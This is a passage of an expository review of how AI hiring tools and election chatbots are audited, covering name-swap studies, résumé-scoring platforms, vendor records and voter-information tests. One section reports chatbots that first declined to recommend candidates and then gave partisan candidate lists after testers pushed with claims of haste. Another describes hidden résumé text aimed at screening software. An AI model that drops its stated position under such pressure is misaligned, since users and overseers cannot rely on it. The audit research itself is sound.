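A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which piece it picks. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the models always picked the most probable piece. They limited most models' answers to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). For the GPT-5 family, they set the limit to 16 and switched off the step-by-step reasoning these models can do before answering. A script then searched for the first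 "yes" or "no" in each answer, and the researchers applied McNemar's test to the results.

Other teams ask the model for a score, a salary or a choice between two applicants. In a forced choice, most models tend to pick whichever candidate comes first in the prompt, as Rozado (2026) found in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, dealt with this by running every comparison 20 times, ten in each order.

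A model audit has one advantage over any field experiment, because the researcher can give a model without memory the same résumé under both names and observe both Y(1) and Y(0). With a human recipient, one of these outcomes is always missing.

The audit leaves out most of what surrounds a hiring decision, including the staff time that interviews take. Employers limit interviews for this reason. In the large-employer experiment they contacted only about 24 percent of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for 91 percent. The audit also uses the researcher's prompt instead of the employer's. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title but no description of the duties or requirements, which an employer would almost certainly include. Finally, no recruiter reads the model's answer and decides whether to act on it, ignore it or look at the résumé again.

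### Fourteen models under one instruction

The table orders the models by the release dates Gao and colleagues give. A positive number means the model favoured white-sounding or male names, and a dagger marks a gap whose 95 percent interval includes zero.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
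| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no data |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
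| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured white-sounding names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women.

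Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This is plausible, but their data are weak evidence for it. They tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so any peculiarity of that model would look like an effect of its age. The later models show no obvious trend. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while a bigger Llama model released four months later has almost none.

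They also report that models which favour Black-sounding names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. But across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is only about 0.3, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

The table's results for GPT-oss-120b need particular caution. The model's output was "yes" for 13 percent of applicants in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test, although the prompt and the kind of profile were the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the gap. A setting may have differed between the two runs.

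Gao and colleagues' human benchmark of 1.6 points is also lower than the 2.1 that Kline and colleagues report and that Bone and colleagues and Keita and colleagues cite. Gao and colleagues describe the 1.6 as the gap that remains after comparing applicants within the same employer and occupation. That comparison should hardly change the estimate, because the experiment was designed to send each job equal numbers of Black and white names, so differences between employers affect both groups alike. The 1.6 is probably a mistake or a result from a narrower analysis.

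Whether GPT-3.5-turbo or employers in the field penalized Black-sounding names more depends on how the gap is measured. Both favored White-named applicants by 2.1 percentage points, but employers contacted few applicants and the model accepted nearly all of them. White-named applicants therefore got about 9 percent more contacts from employers than Black-named ones, but only about 2 percent more acceptances from the model. Measured by rejections, the model's gap looks larger, because it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often. If the model and the employers both select applicants whose quality is above some threshold, and quality follows a bell curve, the model's penalty for a Black-sounding name is about twice as large as the employers'.

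### Gaps that cancel out

Changing the name reversed GPT-5.4-mini's decision in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, or 7.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini still looks like the fairest model in the table because its reversals split almost evenly, with 871 favouring the white-sounding name and 904 the Black-sounding one. Some reversals may be noise, and sending each file twice unchanged would show how many. If identical files received different decisions 1 percent of the time, individual names would explain most of the reversals, in ways that have little to do with race on average.

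Preferences can also cancel out in a more regular way. *Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, tested how language models write and evaluate job applications in 98 US occupations. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for applicants whose gender was assigned at random, and models then scored the applicants and recommended a salary. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the six were OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and one model each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Meta. The project began at Bocconi University, where Elass (2024) and three colleagues registered the plan before the experiment, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan included a condition in which the model does not learn the applicant's gender.

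Men and women got nearly the same average score across all occupations. However, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. In *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (SMC España, 2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School said that a model can therefore look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

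An average gap near zero also depends on which occupations are included. With the same model, an employer that recruits equally from the most male-dominated and most female-dominated occupations would see no gap, while a construction firm with 80 percent of its vacancies in male-dominated trades and 20 percent in female-dominated office jobs would see women score 1.6 percent lower overall.

A small difference in scores can become a larger difference in selection rates, because many applicants score close to the cutoff. When the researchers simulated a first screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass than men. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that this was a simulation. The researchers did not follow any real applicants or measure lost wages.

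In this study, swapping the stated gender on a finished résumé changed its score, the effect that Gao and colleagues measure with names. The models had also written different résumés for men and women, stressing friendliness and helpfulness more often for women. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a separate program could still identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time. The wording affected the scores too. The usual model audit, which holds the résumé fixed, will therefore miss part of the gap if applicants use AI to write their résumés.

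Evidence from another labour market supports the occupational pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when relabelled as men's, and men's CVs for nursing or primary teaching jobs scored higher when relabelled as women's.

Gaps can also run in opposite directions within a single race. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), which covers five leading models, reports that the biases depend on race and gender together. Keita and colleagues summarise the result for one GPT model, which scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would combine the Black women's advantage with the Black men's penalty. *Algorithmic Monocultures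 in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, used records of real applicants and also found disparities in particular positions that disappeared in the pooled data.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

These audits have produced conflicting results since they were first used. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of résumé screening by the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

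In a 2024 audit using real applications for teaching jobs, Gaebler and colleagues found moderate differences by race and gender that changed little when they varied the application materials or the wording of the task. That same year, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found much stronger biases in how three models ranked résumés, as the University of Washington reported in *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). The models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1 percent of cases. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, published by Brookings, identifies Black men as the group most affected.

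These two results are compatible because the models had different tasks. Gaebler and colleagues asked a chat model to assess an applicant. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn each posting and each résumé into a long list of numbers and rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the posting's. An embedding model receives no instruction to be fair and states no decision, so a name can shift the ranking without anything resembling a judgement about the applicant. The 11.1 percent figure also measures how often the comparisons favoured women, not how large the preference was.

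Whether a single model favors women or men can depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 percentage points more often than men. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model what each applicant should earn, its estimates were $899 higher on average for the male versions. The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of their five models and two recruiter roles, by 1 to 3 percent.

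The male and female versions differed in more than names. For example, the men were "technical" professionals and "technical leads", while the women were "understanding" professionals and "people managers". In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

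Other studies without those descriptions still find that models recommend higher salaries for men. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that identifying a job seeker as male raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. In 80,000 further requests that indicated gender only by name, all four models recommended more for men. In the 98-occupation study, models recommended 1.6 percent less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with a large pay gap. The results there also depended on how gender was stated. With names, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

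One possible reason is that a model asked about salary predicts what employers pay, and men earn more in the data from which models learn. Choosing whom to interview looks more like the decisions in which developers train models to avoid prejudice. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by asking the same model what an applicant will probably earn and, separately, what the applicant ought to earn.

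Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with emails about hiring decisions in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. They also describe work by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who found in 2025 that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured the same groups, but their largest racial gap was a quarter as large.

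Part of the effect of context may be arithmetic. Suppose a name lowers an applicant's perceived quality by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts 99 percent of applicants, the gap in acceptance rates is only 0.3 percentage points. If it accepts half, the gap is 4 points. A realistic prompt that makes the model more selective could therefore widen the gap without changing the model's preference. Auditors can check for this by fixing the share of applicants the model may accept and comparing prompts at that share. Any remaining difference between prompts would mean that the context changed the preference itself.

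### When many models share a preference

Employers who use different models may still reject the same applicants if the models have similar preferences. Bone and colleagues measured how similar those preferences are in ten openly available models, testing both the base version of each, which has only learned to continue text, and the post-trained version. Comparing two versions of the same underlying model is a better test of what post-training does than comparing old and new products.

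The study used realistic vacancies and career profiles for 76 graduate occupations, built from labour market data. In each test, a model chose between two applicants. One stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions that combined a Black or white name, a male or female name, and an earlier or later graduation date. With ten vacancies per occupation and 20 repetitions, each model made 121,600 choices.

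Post-training made the models 3.6 percent less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. It also made their choices far more alike. When different decision-makers repeatedly reject the same applicant, the researchers call it systemic exclusion. The rate rose from 5.6 percent among the base models to 17.3 percent among the post-trained ones. Across demographic groups, it ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent, mainly because of age.

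If ten models each rejected half of all applicants independently, only about one applicant in a thousand would be rejected by all ten. Most of the agreement in the experiment is probably harmless, because the post-trained models had become better at recognising relevant skills and degrees. Ten competent recruiters would also agree with one another. But this improvement is hard to separate from bias in training. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the age bias arose during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. This stage also most improved the models' ability to choose qualified applicants.

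The exclusion rates themselves should not be applied to the labour market, because every test chose one of two applicants, whereas a real vacancy may attract hundreds. The ten models were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and employers may prefer larger ones.

### Testing repairs against a field experiment

Telling the model to be fair is the easiest fix, but it does little. In the 98-occupation study, an instruction to be gender-neutral left the bias in scores almost unchanged. An instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20 percent regardless of occupation, many times the gap it was meant to close. When the models were given more detail about an applicant's education and experience, they wrote more similar résumés for men and women, but their scores were still biased.

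Another approach is to change the data a screening system learns from. When an employer trains a system on its past decisions, engineers often rebalance the examples first so that both groups have the same success rate. They then judge whether the system is fair by comparing its choices with past decisions, but if those decisions were discriminatory, the standard for judging fairness is discriminatory too.

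*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, uses a correspondence study to get a better benchmark. In that study, David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Applicants aged about 50 got 18 percent fewer callbacks than those aged about 30, and applicants aged about 65 got 35 percent fewer. Because the résumés were comparable across age groups, a fair employer would have called all the groups back at equal rates. Ordinary hiring records don't provide this benchmark, because the real applicants in one group may be better qualified.

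Sariola and colleagues trained two standard kinds of prediction software, random forests and neural networks, to imitate the employers. Each system selected the top 16 percent of applicants, to match the overall callback rate. Their main measure was the false positive rate, the share of applicants the system selected out of those it should have rejected.

Their example shows how a biased answer key distorts this measure. Employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the system selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, so its false positive rates differ by 10 percentage points. Now suppose that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that the system selects 15 of them. Counting those 20 as rejections raises the false positive rate for younger applicants to 45 out of 120, or 37.5 percent. Suppose also that 20 of the rejected older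 applicants deserved callbacks, and that the system selects 15 of them. Removing those 20 from the rejections lowers the rate for older applicants to 5 out of 80, or about 6 percent. The gap is now about 31 points, although the system's choices are the same.

To correct the real data, the researchers estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback. Starting with the applicants most affected, they changed younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the two groups had equal callback rates. Systems trained on rebalanced data appeared fair when judged by the original decisions but had a disparity of about 10 percent when judged by the corrected ones. Training on corrected decisions reduced the disparity by up to 60 percent compared with rebalancing. When the researchers deliberately made the sample unrepresentative,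 as ordinary hiring records are, a system could appear to discriminate against younger applicants while actually discriminating against older ones.

The experiment justifies how many decisions the researchers changed, but not which ones. Nobody observed what an employer would have done with the same applicant at another age, so the corrected answers are estimates. The researchers also used the same method both to correct the training data and to produce the answers used for scoring, which gives it an advantage over rebalancing in the comparison.

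A model audit could avoid this circularity because it doesn't require knowing which selections are correct. The researchers could give a trained system each résumé twice, changing only the age, and count how often its selection changed.

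## Testing hiring systems and chatbots already in use

An audit of a deployed system tests an AI product as real applicants or users encounter it, so it includes the employer's settings and staff, which an audit of the model alone leaves out. But the tester sees only the final outcome and can't tell from a rejection whether software or a person made the decision.

Contact rates alone can't show whether an employer should fix its screening software or retrain its recruiter. Suppose an employer contacts 25 percent of white-named applicants and 20 percent of Black-named ones. The software may have passed half of each group to the recruiter, who then called 50 percent of those white-named applicants and 40 percent of those Black-named ones. The contact rates would be the same if the software had passed 50 percent of the white-named applicants and 40 percent of the Black-named ones, and the recruiter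 had called half of each group.

### Text that only software reads

The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has funded a field experiment that could show how software affects which applicants get callbacks. The institute's *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring* describes a plan to apply to thousands of jobs and embed the text of the job posting in half of the résumés, where software can read it but people can't. Recruiters see the same résumé either way, so if the hidden text raises the callback rate, software must have read it and favoured résumés that closely match the posting. The researchers also plan to vary race and gender to find out whether this kind of screening affects some groups more than others. The proposal gives no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

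A finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because employers may notice the hidden text and treat it as cheating. According to the magazine Entrepreneur, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10 percent of the résumés it scans with AI, and the hiring platform Greenhouse reported 1 percent. Recruiters warn that the trick can get a candidate eliminated, according to *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025).

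In a hypothetical case, employers call back 20 percent of ordinary applicants, and half of the employers use screening software. Hidden text in an application raises callbacks by 6 percentage points at four fifths of the employers with software. The remaining fifth notice the text and reject the applicant, which lowers callbacks there by 20 points. These effects nearly cancel, so the average effect is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 points at employers with software and 0.4 points across all employers. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points with 80 percent power would take about 157,000 applications with the hidden text and as many without it.

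Comparing the effect between racial groups is also difficult, because a recruiter still screens the applicants the software passes. Suppose the hidden text raises the share of applicants that the software passes from 50 to 70 percent, whatever their race, and the recruiter then calls back 40 percent of the white-named applicants who passed and 30 percent of the Black-named ones. The callback rate rises from 20 to 28 percent for white-named applicants and from 15 to 21 percent for Black-named ones, so the text seems to help white-named applicants more, although the software treats both groups identically.

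Comparing proportional increases avoids this mistake, since both callback rates rise by 40 percent. But equal proportional increases wouldn't prove the software is fair. Software that always passed Black-named applicants at four fifths of the rate for white-named applicants, with or without the hidden text, would also produce equal proportional increases.

### Employers that share a vendor

Kline and colleagues looked for the influence of screening software by comparing employers whose application sites came from the same provider. If the software explained why some firms discriminated more than others, firms with the same provider should have had similar racial gaps. Of the 108 large firms in the experiment, 83 used an outside provider. The researchers sorted the firms into 11 groups, including one for the 25 firms that ran their own sites and another for providers that served only one firm.

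The gap varied between providers by more than chance would explain, but the standard deviation was only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 between firms. The paper attributes 0.1 percent of the variation between firms to providers, but this appears to be a decimal error. The printed calculation divides 0.006 by 0.185 before squaring, but the standard deviation between firms is 0.0185. The corrected share is about 10 percent, still far below the 58 percent that industry accounts for. Firms that required applicants to take a battery of cognitive and personality tests had gaps similar to those of firms that didn't.

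These results are weak evidence about the average gap, because the method detects only differences between providers. If every provider's software penalised Black-sounding names by 2 points, the providers would not differ, even though software caused the whole gap. Two firms with the same provider may also choose different settings, or one may not use automatic screening. In TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*, the sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey suggested that automation could matter more than the researchers realised, because an algorithm might screen on names along with other details. The applications also date from 2019 to 2021, before employers could use today's language models to read résumés.

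### Submitting the same CV ten times

Testers can avoid the attribution problem by playing both the employer and the applicant. Privacy International, a British campaign group, did this with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 (*Technical Annex*, 2026). The group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied with CVs based on their real careers. Each sent the same CV once to each of ten listings, and then ten times to a single listing. They repeated the first step with CVs written by ChatGPT.

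Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* (July 2026) reports that both platforms it tested gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. That outcome depended partly on the pass marks chosen by the testers, who told the platform to reject candidates scoring below 6 out of 10 and to send those scoring between 6 and 9 to interview.

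Repeat submissions like these set the noise level for any comparison between two CVs. If an auditor submits each CV r times, and the scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

Suppose s is 0.8 points. With one submission of each CV, chance alone will produce a difference of more than 2.2 points about one time in twenty. With ten submissions of each, that threshold falls to about 0.7 points. An auditor who submits one CV as Emily's and one as Lakisha's, and finds that Emily scores a point higher, therefore cannot yet rule out chance. A claim about the whole platform would also require many different CVs.

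The noise also harms applicants directly, because most people apply for a given job only once. With the same spread and a pass mark of 6, a candidate whose scores average 6.4 would fail 31 percent of the time. Two identical candidates with that average would get different decisions 43 percent of the time.

Testing copies of a CV both within one listing and across identical listings can help show where the noise in the scores comes from. If the copies get the same score within a listing but different scores across listings, the software is probably interpreting the job description differently each time. Identical applicants for the same job would still get identical scores. Variation within a single listing is more serious because it can put one of two identical applicants ahead of the other.

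Both platforms also scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the ones people had written, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. But the testers had pasted the whole job listing into ChatGPT and asked it to use that information, so those CVs also repeated the employer's wording, which could explain the higher scores. In its reply to the group, Talenteria (2026) denied intentionally favouring AI-written CVs but accepted that one tailored to a job description may look like a better match. If so, the software gives higher scores for the same kind of tailoring that the Wharton researchers plan to hide in their résumés.

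Researchers could separate the effect of who wrote a CV from the effect of having the job listing by testing four versions of each CV. A person and ChatGPT would each write one version with the listing and one without it. Authorship may well have its own effect, since *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality.

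Talenteria also objected that the testers had used a free trial of an older version. At the time, its product ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation. The company has since moved to the GPT-5 family, changed its scoring and let recruiters override the scores. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own model. These changes don't undermine the findings about the version tested, but an audit describes only one version in one configuration. Talenteria also argued that human reviewers may judge the same CV differently on different occasions, which is a fair point because Privacy International had no human reviewers for comparison.

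The two testers didn't vary race or gender, so their experiment measured consistency, not discrimination. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes a test that did vary them, on software that the Taiwanese company Mind Interview makes to score job candidates. Its testers gave invented candidates the same interview answers and changed only their sex, their race or both. They also submitted deliberately good and bad answers to check that the scores responded to quality, because software that gave everybody the same score would otherwise appear fair.

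With an employer's cooperation, researchers can compare hiring with and without the software. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which some groups of finalists came from résumé screening and others from a process that included AI interviews. Finalists from the AI-interview process passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. Researchers can attribute this difference to the change in process, which they couldn't do by sending in applications from outside. They could also use this design to measure racial gaps.

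### What applicants' records add

A vendor's records solve the attribution problem too, because they contain the software's recommendation for each applicant. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications from pymetrics, a company that screened candidates for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. They did not see whom the employers hired.

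They then looked for adverse impact, which occurs when one group is selected at a markedly lower rate than another, whatever the cause. Under the US "four-fifths rule", this means that a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most-selected group's and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The table compares the result for all positions together with the result for each position separately, after correcting for the number of tests.

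| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

In the pooled data, every group is well above the four-fifths threshold. But of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 82 had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those 82 received 26 percent of all applications from Black candidates. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26 percent as the share of Black applicants affected, but the paper puts that share at 31 percent. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications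 would have gone forward.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same procedure flagged far fewer positions for white applicants. Missing data is a bigger concern, since only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race. The researchers expect this to make their count too low, partly because they had to skip positions where fewer than 30 people in a group stated their race. But the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, which could bias the ratios in either direction.

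The records also link the same person's applications to different employers, which correspondence studies rarely do. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendations, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. To find out whether applying elsewhere would have helped, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. But when the researchers limited each person to models that similar applicants had faced, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

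The researchers attribute the excess rejections to the shared vendor. For comparison, they reanalysed data from the 108-employer experiment, where different firms' rejections of the same fictitious applicant looked independent. This comparison offers limited support for their explanation because Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, which may account for some of the excess in the pymetrics data. Separating that effect from the vendor's influence would require records of the same people being assessed by several vendors.

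Unlike the platforms that Privacy International tested, a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same record of play, but that score may still be an inaccurate measure of the person. Applicants can't replay the games for 330 days, so one bad session can count against them in every application they make in that time.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

The pymetrics models score applicants only on how they play. Swapping the names on two applications would therefore reveal no gap, but the records show adverse impact at dozens of positions. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) defines direct discrimination as unequal treatment because of group membership itself, with everything else the decision-maker sees held fixed. Total discrimination is any disparity between groups of equally qualified people. Systemic discrimination is the rest of the total after subtracting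 the direct part, and it arises because unequal treatment elsewhere has changed what the decision-maker sees.

The main example is Griggs v. Duke Power, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule applied equally to Black and white employees, so a paired test with identical diplomas would have found no difference in treatment. But many Black employees who could do the work had no diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma was unrelated to the jobs. The Court ruled against the company.

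Bohren and colleagues measured both parts with a design they call an iterated audit. They asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of invented résumés. Set A had white-sounding names, and set B had Black-sounding names with equivalent work experience. Set C also had Black-sounding names, but with less entry-level experience. The researchers based the shortfall on an earlier field study by Devah Pager, in which employers had turned away Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. With a bar for the average rating of each set, the calculation is

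$$\underbrace{\bar A-\bar C}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(\bar A-\bar B)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(\bar B-\bar C)}_{\text{systemic}}$$

The total gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The direct part was small and statistically insignificant, so nearly all of the gap was systemic. The managers rated set C lower even though the researchers had told them how the difference in experience arose. An ordinary correspondence study would have compared only A with B and found almost no gap.

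A hiring model can produce systemic discrimination without any information about race. If an employer's past recruiters favoured white applicants, a model that learns from current employees will favour people who resemble that workforce. This may have happened at some pymetrics clients, although the company tried to remove bias from each model. But adverse impact alone doesn't prove systemic discrimination. Proving it requires comparing equally qualified applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job.

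The methods therefore answer different questions.

| Method | Direct discrimination | Systemic discrimination | The software's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence study | Yes, up to the callback | No | No |
| Paired test inside a hiring product | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendor's records of real applicants | Not separately | Only mixed with real differences in qualification | Yes |
| Iterated audit | Yes | Yes, for the past discrimination built into the résumés | Only if run on the product |

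Researchers could run an iterated audit on a hiring product by submitting all three sets of résumés to it, but they would first have to decide what "equally qualified" means. If it means having the same experience on paper, set C is less qualified and there is, by definition, no systemic part to measure. If it means being equally able to do the job, a lower score for set C is a disparity the product passes on.

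### Testers posing as voters

Chatbots are easier to test than hiring systems, because software writes every answer and a tester can ask questions as an ordinary user would. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, although few knowingly use them for political information.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the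 wrong day.

A voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer depended heavily on which chatbot they used. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the overall average implies an error rate of about 7 percent for the other four combined.

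Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed how well the test represented its public product. The testers had asked some of the questions through the developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had compared Claude's answers through the developer interface and the website and found them similar. Outsiders can't easily check this because the comparison was internal.

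Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, because companies add instructions, search and other features to the chatbots they offer the public. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now draws on registration deadlines and polling places compiled with election officials, and a test through the developer interface might miss that feature. Experts who tested five models in 2024 rated half of the answers inaccurate, but noted in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public websites.

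A paired test could settle the dispute with relatively few questions. The testers would put each question to both the website and the developer interface on the same day and count the discordant pairs, in which only one of the two answers is right. If the error rate is 33 percent through the developer interface and 20 percent on the website, and a quarter of the pairs are discordant, about 115 questions would be enough to detect the difference with 80 percent power. The testers should also ask each question twice on the website, since some answers will change from one attempt to the next.

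A chatbot's error rate should also be compared with a baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time, and compared their failures with those of search engines. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich argued that such comparisons are important because traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral. For voting logistics, the baseline would be the error rate of people who look up the same questions with a search engine. It also matters whether a chatbot directs voters to a source where they could catch a mistake. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

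### Varying who asks

The seven-chatbot test measured accuracy and reported no comparison between kinds of user, so it is not an audit study in the strict sense. NPR also ran a smaller test that varied the user. Its reporters asked five chatbots about races in New York, posing as a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York opposed to gun regulation. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, and Gemini refused all three.

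The chatbots may have treated the independent differently because of the missing party label. But abortion and gun regulation also divide the parties more clearly than the cost of living does, so a chatbot could match the other two voters to candidates more easily. To separate these explanations, the testers would have to give all three voters the same concern, change only the political label, and repeat each conversation many times.

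The companies questioned how often real users have such conversations. OpenAI said that the experiment was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic found requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of a sample of US Claude conversations from late September, according to Bot Mutiny. Researchers need usage records to measure how common a request is, because an audit shows only how a chatbot responds to it. Even a tiny percentage can amount to many people when a product has millions of users.

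The political scientists Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart and the computer scientist Chara Podimata are studying user differences more systematically. Hsu reported in the New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they had found chatbots' answers can depend on who is asking. But the researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, because they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

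One difficulty is that some answers should vary between users. Voters in Michigan and Nevada have different deadlines, so a chatbot that uses a person's location to give the right one is working properly. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the location the same and scoring each answer against the official rules. They can also use three accounts, two with identical histories and a third that differs only in details that suggest another race, age or party. If all three ask the same question at the same moment, the difference between the identical accounts shows how much answers vary by chance, and only a larger difference from the third account is evidence that the user's identity changed the answer.

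## Sending AI-written messages to real recipients

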